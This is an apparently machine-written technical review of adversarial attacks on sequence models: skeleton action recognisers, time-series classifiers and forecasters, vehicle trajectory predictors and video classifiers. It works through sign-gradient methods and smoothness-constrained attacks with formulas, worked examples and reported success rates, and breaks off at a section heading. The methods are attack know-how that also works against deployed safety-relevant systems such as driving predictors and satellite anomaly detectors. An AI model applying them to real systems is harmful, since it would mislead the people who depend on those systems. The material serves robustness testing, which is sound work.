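# Adversarial attacks on motion and time-series data that account for temporal dependence

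## Sequence data and the choices that define a test

An adversarial attack makes small, computed changes to an input so that a trained machine-learning model gets it wrong. Researchers developed most such attacks on images. The same procedure also works on sequences, such as a recording of a moving body or a series of electricity readings, but each value in a sequence depends on the values before and after it. An attack that treats these values as independent can produce a movement that no body could make. Since about 2020, researchers have also built a smaller set of attacks that account for this dependence, mostly to test how models handle changes that could really occur.

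An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly and on purpose so that a model gets it wrong, while its true meaning stays the same. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classes the making of such examples as evasion: it happens after training, when the model is already in use, and leaves the model itself untouched. To state the task exactly, write x for the clean input, y for the right answer, f for the model and L for the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer moves away from y. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the model. An attack raises it by adjusting the input:

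maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here δ is the perturbation, the difference between the changed input and the clean one, and ε is the budget. The ∞ sign means that the budget limits the largest change in any single coordinate. With ε = 0.01, every number in the input may move by up to 0.01 at the same time. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (Su, Bao and Zhang, 2026) starts from the same formula. The usual way to solve it, used by I-FGSM and MI-FGSM, the two standard algorithms from image research, is to compute how the loss responds to each coordinate and then take many small steps that increase the loss. The constraint does not depend on the order of the time steps, so the same perturbations would be allowed if the frames of a recording were shuffled.

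### Three kinds of sequence

A skeleton recording stores the positions of a person's joints, frame by frame, as an array of T frames × J joints × 3 coordinates. With 25 joints, a frame holds 75 numbers and a clip of 70 frames holds 5,250. An action recogniser takes this array and returns a label such as "drinking water". Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) review the main designs in *3D Skeleton-Based Action Recognition*. Graph networks treat joints as nodes and bones as links, and pass information along those links. Transformers turn each joint in each frame into a separate token, marked with its place and time, and learn which tokens are relevant to each other. Many recognisers also take the frame-to-frame difference of each joint as an extra input, so jitter appears directly in what the model receives.

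Three skeleton datasets recur in the attack literature. *NTU RGB+D* (Shahroudy, Liu and colleagues, 2016) introduced NTU60, which has more than 56,000 clips of 40 people performing 60 kinds of action. *NTU RGB+D 120* (Liu, Shahroudy and colleagues, 2019) extended it to NTU120, which has 114,480 clips of 106 people in 120 classes, recorded with Microsoft's Kinect v2 depth sensor. *Motion Capture Database HDM05*, from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, describes HDM05, which contains more than three hours of studio motion capture made in 2005. Attack papers usually count HDM05 as 2,337 sequences in 130 classes. However, the institute also offers a hand-cut version with roughly 1,500 clips in about 100 classes, and some attack papers merge classes before training, so success rates on HDM05 are comparable only if the cutting and grouping match.

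A time series is an array of T time steps × D variables. A classifier takes the whole series and returns one label. A forecaster takes a window of L past time steps and predicts the next H, then moves forward one step and repeats, so a series of length T yields T − L − H + 1 pairs of input and target. Su and colleagues set both L and H to 96, so a reading in the middle of the series appears in 96 input windows, at a different position in each.

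Models that predict the motion of road users take past positions as input and output future ones. Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) test a predictor of the kind a self-driving car needs to anticipate other vehicles. It receives 12 past positions at intervals of 0.1 seconds and returns 100 possible versions of the next 12, because the future is uncertain. Their attack alters the path of one other car, taken from 1,024 left turns that 16 people drove in a simulator. The altered past consists of only 24 numbers, two coordinates for each position.

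### How one frame constrains the next

Let xₜ be the position of a joint in frame t, and Δt the time between frames. Velocity is the difference between successive positions divided by Δt, vₜ = (xₜ − xₜ₋₁)/Δt. The same calculation applied to velocity gives acceleration, aₜ = (vₜ − vₜ₋₁)/Δt, and applied to acceleration it gives jerk. Since Δt is a small fraction of a second, each division magnifies any irregularity in the positions.

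Take someone reaching for a cup. An influential theory, which *Invariant properties of upper limb movement trajectory control* traces to Hogan and colleagues, holds that the nervous system plans such a reach so as to keep total squared jerk as low as possible. The hand then follows

x(t) = x₀ + (x₁ − x₀)(10τ³ − 15τ⁴ + 6τ⁵)

where x₀ is the start, x₁ the end and τ the share of the time that has passed. Suppose that the reach covers 30 cm in one second and a camera records ten frames a second. At 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 seconds the hand has covered 9.5, 15.0 and 20.5 cm. Anyone who knew the outer two values could fill in the middle one. This is temporal dependence: the values around a value leave it little freedom.

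Moving only the middle frame forward by 1 cm changes the hand's speed from 55 cm per second on both sides of that frame to 65 before it and 45 after. The acceleration there goes from zero to a braking of 2 m/s², which exceeds the clean reach's peak of about 1.7. At 30 frames per second, the same shift would produce 18 m/s². Moving every frame forward by 1 cm uses the same budget but leaves the velocities unchanged. Wang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Robustness of Skeleton-based Action Recognition under Adversarial Attack*, conclude for this reason that the size of a perturbation is not a reliable guide to whether people will notice it. They argue that the problem is worse than with images because a skeleton has fewer than 100 degrees of freedom, which leaves few places to hide a change.

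The reach's eleven frames contain 33 numbers, but the formula produces all of them from seven: three for the starting point, three for the end point and one for the duration. Reaches of this type therefore lie on a thin surface inside a much larger space of possible recordings. Natural motions in general also lie in a small part of the space of all sequences, called the motion manifold. *Motion Generation Review* (2024) defines it as the subspace of valid motion. No formula describes the whole manifold, and even the formula for reaching is only approximate. *Quantifying kinematics of purposeful movements to real, imagined, or absent functional objects* reports that the hand is still moving at the end of the reach, where the theory predicts a stop. Researchers therefore learn the manifold from recordings. *MoManifold* (2024), for example, presents a model that learns which accelerations are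 plausible for each joint and scores a motion by its distance from them.

Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quality-Preserving Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-based Human Action Recognition* that natural motions are sparse in this space, so a close neighbour of a natural motion may well be unnatural. However, *BASAR* (Diao, Shao and colleagues, 2021) found adversarial examples on the manifold of natural motions across several models and datasets, so a filter that rejects off-manifold motions would not catch every attack. The extended study, *Understanding the Vulnerability of Skeleton-based Human Activity Recognition via Black-box Attack* (2022), adds that a person could in theory perform such motions, although using them against a working system would depend on how that system is set up.

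### What the tester decides beforehand

Two tests of the same model can give very different results if they are set up differently, most obviously if they have different goals. Wang and colleagues test action recognisers with three goals: any wrong label, a ranking that puts the true label outside the top three or five, and a specific wrong label chosen in advance. The last is the hardest, though how hard depends on the two actions. Turning "clapping over the head" into "raising two hands" takes little visible change, but turning "running" into "squat" without anyone noticing is much harder. Forecasting models don't output labels, so the tester tries either to increase the error in any direction or to push the forecasts up or down. For trajectory prediction, the goal can be a large error, a prediction close to a chosen path, or a predicted collision that will not happen. Schumann and colleagues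 add the reverse case, a real collision that is missing from the prediction. They consider this far more dangerous, because a false alarm leads only to needless braking.

Whatever the goal, the true answer must stay the same after the change, and the formula does not guarantee this. If the clapping motion has really become a motion of raising two hands, the recogniser is right. The problem is subtler with trajectories, where the recorded future serves as the right answer. Schumann and colleagues describe a car about to turn left whose altered past leaves it unable to make the turn. A model that then predicts no left turn is correct, but the test counts its prediction as an error.

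Access is the second decision. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Hard No-Box Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-Based Human Action Recognition*, distinguish five levels:

| Level of access | What the tester can use |
|---|---|
| Full ("white-box") | The model's parameters, hence exact gradients, and labels |
| Queries only | The model's answers to inputs of the tester's choice, and labels |
| Surrogate only | Training data and labels, with which to train a substitute model |
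| Labelled data only ("soft no-box") | Data with labels; no model, queries or training data |
| Unlabelled data only ("hard no-box") | Recordings without labels; no model, queries or training data |

A surrogate is a substitute model that the tester attacks in the hope that the resulting examples transfer, meaning that they also fool the real model. The term "black-box" is ambiguous because NIST and others use it both for attacks by query and for attacks by transfer. Some systems answer a query with a confidence score and others with only the final label, which gives an attacker less to work with. According to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, while Lu and colleagues say that attacks on skeleton recognisers take tens of thousands, enough to arouse suspicion. Developers who test their own model have full access and should normally use it, because it comes closest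 to the worst case. Tests with less access show them how much of that worst case an outsider could reach.

What counts as a small change depends on the unit in which the budget is set. Lu and colleagues allow each joint coordinate to move by 0.006 to 0.01 in the scale of their pre-processed data. Su and colleagues allow each value in a series to change by 10% of itself, so larger values can change more and a value of zero cannot change. Schumann and colleagues allow a car's position to shift by 0.9 m, the space left on each side when a 1.7 m wide vehicle drives in the middle of a 3.5 m wide lane. They also limit changes in the car's acceleration to 2 m/s² and in the curvature of its path to 0.05 per metre. Wang and colleagues set no fixed limit and instead subtract a penalty for visible change from the attack's gain. A success rate from such a test means little unless the size of the changes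 is reported with it.

Testers measure attacks on classifiers by success rate, the share of inputs on which the attack changes the model's answer. Lu and colleagues call this the fooling rate. The denominator varies between papers. Wang and colleagues attack only motions that the model classified correctly, whereas a plain count of changed labels also includes cases where the attack corrected a mistake. For forecasts, testers report the rise in mean squared or mean absolute error as a percentage of the error on clean data. For trajectories, they use displacement error in metres, either averaged over all predicted steps (ADE) or at the last step alone (FDE). The report should also include the clean figures. The predictor that Schumann and colleagues attacked had an average error of 0.115 m on clean input.

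### Five places for temporal structure

None of these decisions obliges a tester to respect the order of the frames. Temporal structure can enter a test at five places, and a single attack may use more than one of them:

- The constraint can cover more than the size of each change. Wang and colleagues penalise differences in acceleration between the clean and the altered motion as well as differences in position.
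- The gradient can carry information from one frame to another. Lu and colleagues add to each frame's gradient the gradients of the next frames, weighted by a model of how the motion develops.
- The variables that the attack perturbs need not be the recorded ones. Schumann and colleagues change a car's acceleration and curvature, then compute the positions that follow from them.
- A learned model of natural sequences can guide the search. Chang and colleagues use a diffusion model, a generative network that learns to turn noise into realistic data, and make their changes inside its internal representation of a motion.
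- Overlapping forecast windows can share their timestamps. Su and colleagues require every window that contains a given reading to carry the same perturbation at that point, since the underlying record can hold only one value for it.

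## Running I-FGSM and MI-FGSM on a sequence, and what they ignore

Backpropagation, the procedure that computes how the loss depends on each model parameter during training, can also compute how the loss depends on each number in the input. The result is the raw gradient g. It has one entry per input coordinate, giving the rate at which the loss changes when that coordinate moves and all the others stay fixed. For the 70-frame skeleton clip described earlier, g has 5,250 entries. FGSM, I-FGSM, PGD and MI-FGSM all convert g into a perturbation. They differ in how often they compute g, where they start, and whether they reuse earlier gradients.

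### The sign step

Close to the clean input, the loss is approximately linear in the perturbation:

L(f(x + δ), y) ≈ L(f(x), y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

The budget lets each δᵢ take any value from −ε to ε, whatever values the others take, so an attack can maximise each product gᵢδᵢ separately. The best choice is +ε where gᵢ is positive and −ε where it is negative, which gives δᵢ = ε·sign(gᵢ). This raises the linearised loss by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient entries, the largest increase the budget allows. The size of gᵢ determines how much coordinate i contributes to the increase, but not how far the coordinate moves.

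A step proportional to the gradient is steepest when the budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation rather than the change in each coordinate. With a gradient of (0.2, −0.1, 0.3, −0.2, 0.1) and a limit of 0.05 per coordinate, the sign step raises the linearised loss by 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045. Scaling the gradient until its largest entry reaches 0.05 raises it by only 0.032, because the other four coordinates change by less than the limit allows.

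Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the sign step and used it to explain why imperceptible changes can mislead a model. If the gradient entries have an average magnitude of m, a sign step of size ε raises the linearised loss by εmn, where n is the number of coordinates. This increase grows with n even though each coordinate still moves by only ε. In the skeleton clip, changing each of the 5,250 coordinates by 0.01 raises the linearised loss as much as changing a single coordinate of average influence by 52.5.

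For logistic regression, a linear classifier, the sign step finds the exact worst-case perturbation within the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and the attack raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99% with a budget of 0.25 on pixel values between 0 and 1. In a deep network, the gradient changes as the input moves, so the best direction at the clean input may be wrong for some coordinates a short distance away. The later methods therefore take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one.

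### From one step to many

FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, computes the gradient once and spends the whole budget on it: x′ = x + ε·sign(g). Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, turned this into I-FGSM, which they named the basic iterative method, or BIM:

1. Start from the clean input.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current, partly altered input.
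3. Move every coordinate by a small step α, up or down according to the sign of its gradient entry.
4. Clip the result: return any coordinate that is now more than ε from its clean value to the edge of the allowed interval.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of iterations.

The update at iteration k is x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = clip(x⁽ᵏ⁾ + α·sign(g⁽ᵏ⁾)). For images with pixel values from 0 to 255, Kurakin and colleagues set α to 1 and ran the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε iterations. With ε = 16, this makes 20 iterations, four more than the minimum needed to reach the edge of the budget. On 50,000 photographs, I-FGSM beat FGSM at budgets below 48. At large budgets, FGSM's noise destroyed the image, while I-FGSM made finer changes. Both methods return an altered input whether or not the model's output has changed, so the tester still has to run the model on it.

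Clipping also keeps pixels inside their valid range, but sensor readings often have no such range. Tariq, Le and Woo (2022), in *Towards an Awareness of Time Series Anomaly Detection Models' Adversarial Vulnerability*, therefore rescaled their data to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, so their perturbation budget of 0.1 is a tenth of a standard deviation.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) generalizes the same procedure as projected gradient descent (PGD). After each step, PGD replaces the result with the nearest point in a set of allowed inputs, an operation called projection. If the set is the box defined by ε, projection is the same as clipping, and PGD differs from I-FGSM only in starting from a random point inside the box, usually several times. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on five images, from 100,000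 random starts each, and obtained very similar final losses. They conjectured that no attack based on gradients alone would do much better, though their evidence comes from handwritten digits and small photographs.

PGD's random start is useful when a tester wants to push a forecast as far as possible, in squared error, from the model's forecast on clean data. At the clean input, both this error and its gradient are zero. I-FGSM starts there and steps by the sign of the gradient, which is also zero, so it never moves. PGD starts at a different point, where it has a gradient to follow.

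MI-FGSM adds momentum, a running sum of past gradients. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, defined it as

m⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = μ·m⁽ᵏ⁾ + g⁽ᵏ⁾/‖g⁽ᵏ⁾‖₁

x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = x⁽ᵏ⁾ + α·sign(m⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾)

where m⁽⁰⁾ is zero and ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient entries. Dividing by this sum prevents an iteration with unusually large gradients from dominating the total. The momentum factor μ determines how much of the past remains. With μ = 0 the method is I-FGSM, and with μ = 1, the value that worked best, m is the plain sum of all normalised gradients so far. The step size is ε divided by the number of iterations, so the perturbation cannot leave the budget and the attack needs no clipping.

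Momentum is meant to help adversarial examples transfer to other models. Dong and colleagues made adversarial images on the image classifier Inception v3 and tested them on Inception v4. With 1,000 images, ten iterations and a perturbation budget of 16 out of 255, FGSM fooled Inception v4 28.2% of the time, I-FGSM 22.8% and MI-FGSM 48.8%. I-FGSM and MI-FGSM both fooled Inception v3 itself 100% of the time, so a developer with full access to the model gains little from momentum. Dong and colleagues attribute the difference in transfer to overfitting. In their explanation, I-FGSM follows peculiarities in the loss of the model used to make the images, which other models do not share, while MI-FGSM's sum of gradients over iterations changes direction less often. They also mention that steadier directions may simply produce larger perturbations in total.

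Researchers still use all four methods as baselines. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (Tao, Long and colleagues, 2025) presents them as the basis of current attacks on images and builds its own attack on MI-FGSM. For time series, *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification* (2025) compares its perturbations with those of FGSM. *GENADA* (2026) describes iterative sign attacks as the usual starting point, and lists temporal dependence, smoothness and feasibility in the application as constraints that matter more for sequences than for images.

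Tao and colleagues raise two objections to the sign step that apply to any kind of data. First, α is ε divided by the number of iterations, so a tester who wants 20 iterations instead of ten has to start again with smaller steps. Second, sign steps need not converge, even on simple problems with a single optimum. A sign step has the same length however small the gradient is, so a coordinate close to its best value keeps jumping back and forth across it. In a sequence, two neighbouring frames may therefore end up a step apart only because one was moving up when the iterations ended.

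### Two iterations on a five-frame series

Suppose the input is the series 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, the positions of an object moving at constant speed. The perturbation budget is 0.1, the step size is 0.05 and the momentum factor is 1. The table gives a gradient for each of two iterations and shows how I-FGSM and MI-FGSM use them.

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean series | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
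| Gradient, iteration 1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| Series after iteration 1, both attacks | 0.05 | 0.95 | 2.05 | 2.95 | 4.05 |
| Gradient, iteration 2 | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| Running sum in MI-FGSM | 0.11 | −0.33 | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0.33 |
| Final perturbation, I-FGSM | 0 | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Final perturbation, MI-FGSM | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

In the first iteration, MI-FGSM has no earlier gradient to add, so both attacks take the same step and then compute the same second gradient. Its sign is unchanged in four of the five frames, and both attacks move those frames to the edge of the budget. In frame 1 the sign has flipped. I-FGSM follows the new sign and returns the frame to its clean value. MI-FGSM adds the two normalised entries, 0.2/0.9 and −0.1/0.9, and moves the frame up a second time because the sum is still positive.

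This sum runs over iterations, not frames, so the running total for frame 1 contains only the gradient entries of frame 1. The common divisor of 0.9 uses all five entries, but it only changes how much each iteration counts relative to the others. MI-FGSM does not make the motion carry on smoothly from frame to frame, although the word "momentum" can suggest this when the data records a moving body. In this example, its result is slightly rougher than that of I-FGSM, which left the first frame unchanged.

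The clean series advances by 1 in every interval. After MI-FGSM it reads 0.1, 0.9, 2.1, 2.9, 4.1, so it advances by 0.8, 1.2, 0.8 and 1.2. No position has changed by more than 0.1, but the object's speed now alternates between 20% too slow and 20% too fast. The frames with the weakest and strongest gradient entries in the first iteration moved equally far, although the strongest entry was three times as large.

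### What the budget allows in acceleration

Acceleration depends on the second difference of the positions, xₜ₋₁ − 2xₜ + xₜ₊₁, divided by the square of the time between frames. If the perturbation alternates between +ε and −ε, the two neighbours of a frame both lie on the opposite side of it, and the second difference changes by

ε + 2ε + ε = 4ε

With a budget of 1 cm at 30 frames per second, the alternating perturbation adds an acceleration of 4 × 0.01 × 30² = 36 m/s². That is twice what moving a single frame added in the example of reaching for a cup, where the unperturbed motion peaked at about 1.7 m/s². At 120 frames per second, the same perturbation would add 576 m/s².

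A perturbation within the budget can change a second difference by at most 4ε, which limits acceleration too loosely to be useful. At 30 frames per second, a tester would have to reduce ε to about half a millimetre to keep the added acceleration below the reach's own peak. That would also rule out moving the whole reach sideways by 1 cm, which adds no acceleration. Schumann and colleagues did not rely on a position limit alone for their cars because it would also have allowed too much acceleration. With positions 0.1 seconds apart, an alternating shift of 0.9 m would imply 360 m/s², or 180 times their separate limit on changes in acceleration.

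Perfect alternation is the worst case, and a real gradient may not produce it. If the signs were instead random, like coin tosses, a frame's sign would differ from both neighbours a quarter of the time, from one of them half the time and from neither a quarter of the time. The average size of the change in the second difference would be 2ε, which is still 18 m/s² in the example. The perturbation is smooth only over long runs of the same sign, and even then each change of sign causes a jump of 2ε from one frame to the next.

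### Sign attacks on real time series

In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification*, Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues (2019) applied FGSM and I-FGSM to time series without changing them to account for time. They knew of only one earlier attack on a time series classifier, against a nearest-neighbour method on a single simulated dataset. They attacked a ResNet, a deep convolutional network, trained on each of the 85 datasets in the UCR archive, a standard collection for time series classification. With a budget of 0.1, FGSM reduced its accuracy by 43.2% on average and I-FGSM by 56.89%. On the Ham dataset, accuracy fell from 80% to 21%. The attacks did not use the true labels of the test series, so someone with only the recordings and the model could repeat them.

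Series with few time steps, such as one of Italian power demand with only 24 readings, were harder to attack. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues attribute this to the smaller total change that a short series allows, which agrees with the factor n in the formula εmn. Three of the six most resistant datasets were simulated, and they may have been hard to attack because people had designed their classes to look clearly different.

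Anomaly detectors are also vulnerable. Tariq and colleagues used FGSM and PGD to attack several of them, including one that the Korean Aerospace Research Institute uses to monitor a satellite. Small perturbations led this detector to mark the entire input as anomalous. In other tests, detectors' performance fell to as low as 0%. These results show that the standard attacks can change a model's output on sequences, but not that a sensor could plausibly have produced the altered readings.

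Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *SWAP*, a paper on a less conspicuous attack, applied FGSM to a photograph and to a time series and compared the results by eye. The noise was invisible in the photograph, but in the series it appeared as a sawtooth with sharp peaks. A plotted series is a single line, so a point that departs from its neighbours is easy to see. *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification* describes FGSM's perturbations as nearly square waves. The two descriptions are consistent, because after a single sign step the perturbation has practically only two values, +ε and −ε. It is a square wave where the sign persists for several time steps and a sawtooth where the sign flips at every step.

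Ismail Fawaz and colleagues, on the other hand, call the FGSM noise they added to a heartbeat recording imperceptible. Both groups ran their main experiments on the UCR archive with the same perturbation limit of 0.1, so the disagreement probably comes from differences between the series. An alternation of 0.1 stands out on a smooth curve and can vanish in one that already fluctuates by that much. Neither paper reports a test with human observers, and the only evidence for the sawtooth is plotted examples. However, a perturbation that a viewer would miss still changes the second differences, so a filter that monitors acceleration could respond to it.

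### Where the attack treats frames as independent

A common explanation for these jagged results is that the gradient itself does not account for time. Lu and colleagues write that the partial derivative of the loss for a given frame "assumes each frame is independent". This is correct in one sense but misleading in another, which affects where a tester should look for a fix.

A partial derivative measures how the loss changes when one frame changes and the others stay fixed. But if a person's hand is 1 cm further forward in one frame, it will be further forward in the next frame too. The raw gradient omits this dependence between frames because it comes from the body's movement and the model has no equation for it. The weighted gradients that Lu and colleagues add are meant to compensate for this.

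But the raw gradient does not treat the frames as if the model had judged each one separately. In a recogniser that receives frame-to-frame differences, vₜ = xₜ − xₜ₋₁, position xₜ enters two of them, the one that ends at frame t and the one that begins there. By the chain rule,

∂L/∂xₜ = ∂L/∂vₜ − ∂L/∂vₜ₊₁

so the entry for frame t already contains information about frame t + 1. A network that passes information along the whole clip goes further: the gradient at any frame can depend on the contents of every other frame. Backpropagation retraces all these connections. If the model mixes frames, so does its raw gradient.

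The same equation suggests one source of the sawtooth. The two terms cancel, leaving the entry close to zero, if the loss responds in the same way to neighbouring differences, and they add up if it responds in opposite ways. A gradient that reaches the input through frame differences is therefore largest where the model is sensitive to irregular movement. Elsewhere the entries are small but nonzero, and the sign function turns each of them into a full step.

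Independence enters at four other points, all of which come after the gradient or around it:

- The budget is a box. Each coordinate has its own interval, and what happens to one frame has no bearing on what the next may do.
- The sign step decides the direction of each coordinate from that coordinate's entry alone. Once the gradient is known, someone could shuffle the frames, apply the step and the clipping, and restore the order, and the result would be the same.
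- The linear approximation is a sum with one term per coordinate. It has no term for the joint effect of moving two adjacent frames together. Repeated gradients make up for this in part, since each new one takes into account where all the frames have moved.
- In forecasting, a tester who attacks overlapping windows one at a time can give the same reading a different perturbation in each of them.

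In the five-frame example, the result depends heavily on the budget. Suppose the tester keeps the raw gradient but requires all five frames to move by the same amount. The gradient entries sum to 0.2 − 0.1 + 0.3 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, which is positive, so the best step of size 0.05 raises every frame by 0.05. The object's speed stays constant, and the linearised loss rises by 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015, a third of what the free sign step achieved. The raw gradient can therefore produce a perfectly smooth attack, though with a smaller effect. A uniform shift can never raise the linearised loss more than the free sign step does, because the absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values.

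PGD suits such changes because it works with any set of allowed inputs onto which the tester can project. Mądry and colleagues presented the box as one notion of similarity between images and called for more comprehensive ones. The box has remained the default for sequences mainly because the algorithms were introduced with it.

### Evidence from video classifiers

Experiments on video can test more directly whether I-FGSM uses time. A video classifier receives a stack of frames, usually 16 or 32, and applies filters that span several frames at once. In *Just One Moment*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2020) used I-FGSM to alter only one frame of each clip (33 milliseconds at 30 frames per second). They tested three classifiers, I3D, SlowFast and ir-CSN, on 4,000 clips from Kinetics-400, a large collection of human action videos. When they chose the most vulnerable frame for each model, an attack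 with a budget of 4 out of 255 fooled I3D in 95% of cases, SlowFast in 90% and ir-CSN in 79%.

Which frames were vulnerable depended on the model's design. In I3D they were frames 3, 7, 11 and so on up to 31. The first layers of I3D reduce 32 frames to eight, and the first filter covers five frames, with most of its weight on the last one. SlowFast has two branches, one that processes every frame and one that processes every fourth. The vulnerable frames were exactly the eight that reach both branches. In ir-CSN, whose first layers treat all frames alike, vulnerability was high throughout, with no such pattern. The gradient of a frame therefore reflects how the model combines that frame with others, and the pattern is unrelated to the action in the video.

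Hwang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Shuffling for Defending Deep Action Recognition Models against Adversarial Attacks*, compared three ways of perturbing a whole clip. They selected 1,900 clips that four classifiers all recognised correctly and ran I-FGSM for 30 iterations with a perturbation budget of 4/255. The ordinary version optimised all frames jointly. The second computed each frame's perturbation separately and then combined them, and the third used the same perturbation for every frame. The table shows how many clips each model still recognised, so lower figures mean a stronger attack.

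| Model | All frames jointly | Frame by frame | Same perturbation in every frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 0.3% | 1.0% | 17.9% |
| SlowFast | 2.3% | 5.7% | 27.5% |
| ir-CSN | 8.3% | 11.8% | 26.6% |
| X3D | 1.8% | 2.4% | 8.3% |

Joint optimisation was the strongest for all four models, which would be hard to explain if I-FGSM treated the frames as unrelated. However, it beat the frame-by-frame version by only 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points. The frame-by-frame version also used some temporal information, because it computed each frame's gradient through a model that processes the whole clip. The static perturbation, the video counterpart of moving all five frames of the series by the same amount, did much worse. This is partly because it has only 1/32 as many numbers to adjust in a 32-frame clip, which is unrelated to timing.

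Changing the order of the frames gives stronger evidence. Hwang and colleagues attacked the clips with ordinary I-FGSM, then shuffled the frames, keeping each frame's perturbation with it. I3D, SlowFast and ir-CSN recovered to more than 50% accuracy however much the frames were shuffled. They also filled the whole clip with copies of a single attacked frame. I3D's accuracy rose to 61.1%, compared with 69.1% for copies of a clean frame. The perturbation still matched its image, but most copies were now at the wrong point in time, and the attack lost most of its effect.

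The group proposed shuffling as a defence. When predictions from ten random shuffles of each clip were combined, I3D recognised 94.1% of attacked clips, but X3D recognised only 37.6%. The group also tried an attack that takes the defence into account, and I3D recognised 97.6% of those clips. Such an attack should do at least as well as one that ignores the defence. This one did worse, which suggests it was poorly tuned, so neither I3D figure is a safe estimate of the worst case. The defence also depends on these video models' heavy reliance on backgrounds and objects. They still recognised over 60% of the clips after a single clean frame had replaced all the others. A skeleton recording has no background, and shuffling it would destroy much of the information the recogniser uses.

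To separate the model's use of time from the motion in the recording, Hwang and colleagues ran I-FGSM on clips in which every frame was the same clean picture. The attack produced markedly different perturbations for the identical frames, and this variation came entirely from the way the classifier processes successive frames. I-FGSM exploited the model's temporal structure, but it did not require the perturbed clip to resemble a motionless scene.

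## Limiting a perturbation by smoothness, time alignment and frequency

The simplest way to make an attack account for time is to keep its gradient and redefine what counts as a small change. Researchers have replaced the box constraint, which limits each value separately, with measures that compare whole sequences, such as differences in acceleration, distances that tolerate shifts in time, and limits on frequency. The choice of measure affects which perturbations count as small. For example, moving a whole motion sideways doesn't change its acceleration, so a measure based only on acceleration treats the change as zero, but one of the frequency limits rules it out.

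### Matching acceleration and bone lengths

Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, proposed an attack on skeleton recognisers that has no box at all, and Wang and colleagues published the full version in 2021. It builds on a formulation by Carlini and Wagner, who searched for the smallest perturbation that changes a model's answer, where I-FGSM searches for the largest loss within a budget. SMART minimises

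L = 0.4·C + 0.6·P

The classification loss C falls as the model's output moves towards a wrong answer, and the perceptual loss P rises as the perturbation becomes easier to see.

C depends on the goal. To cause any wrong label, SMART minimises the negative cross-entropy between the model's predictions before and after the change, which drives the two apart. To push the true label out of the top three or five, it makes the predictions as even as possible across all classes and stops once the label has dropped out. To cause a specific wrong label, it minimises the cross-entropy between the prediction and that label. A reimplementation of the any-wrong-label version should use the predicted label as the fixed side of the comparison, because with the full set of predicted probabilities the gradient at the clean motion is zero and the attack never starts. I-FGSM has the same problem with forecasts.

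The perceptual loss is

P = 0.7·(change in bone lengths) + 0.3·(0.6·‖q̂ − q‖² + 0.4·‖q̂″ − q″‖²)

where q is the clean motion, q̂ the altered one, and q″ and q̂″ are their accelerations, computed from differences between frames. The bone term compares the lengths of 24 bones with the clean recording in each frame. It does not require constant lengths, because tracking errors make them vary even in clean data. The 2019 version also gives the joints of the spine twice the weight of the others, since jitter in the torso is more noticeable.

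The acceleration term is what connects the frames. If δₜ is the perturbation of a joint in frame t, the gradient of this term at frame t is proportional to

δₜ₋₂ − 4δₜ₋₁ + 6δₜ − 4δₜ₊₁ + δₜ₊₂

A uniform shift makes this sum zero, so the term does not reduce it. A perturbation that alternates between +ε and −ε makes the sum 16ε, so the term strongly reduces the perturbation at every frame. The effect of the 0.6 and 0.4 weights depends on how the tester computes acceleration. Dividing the second difference by the squared time between frames multiplies the acceleration term by 810,000 at 30 frames per second.

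SMART penalises differences in acceleration between the original and perturbed motions. Wang and colleagues rejected simply smoothing the motion because that dampens jumps and other vigorous movements. They tried derivatives up to the fourth and found that position, acceleration and the fourth derivative worked well together, although the fourth added little. Using consecutive derivatives, such as position, velocity and acceleration, constrained the attack too much.

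SMART minimises L with at most 300 iterations of Adam, a standard optimiser that adapts the step size for each coordinate. At the clean motion, the penalty's gradient is zero, and Adam's first step is almost the same size in every coordinate. SMART's first step is therefore an ordinary sign step, and the penalty affects only later steps.

The table shows average success rates against five recognisers. MHAD is a small motion capture dataset with 659 clips of 11 actions.

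| Goal | HDM05 | MHAD | NTU60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label | 98.8% | 96.7% | 97.9% |
| True label outside the top three | 92.3% | 72.5% | 97.1% |
| True label outside the top five | 86.9% | 59.8% | 94.2% |
| Randomly chosen wrong label | 80.2% | 71.6% | 89.7% |

MHAD has only 11 classes, so removing the true label from the top five means pushing it into the bottom six. Success rates also varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. With randomly chosen labels on NTU60, SMART succeeded in 49% of cases against HRNN, a recurrent network, and in more than 99% against each of the four graph networks.

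### What viewers noticed

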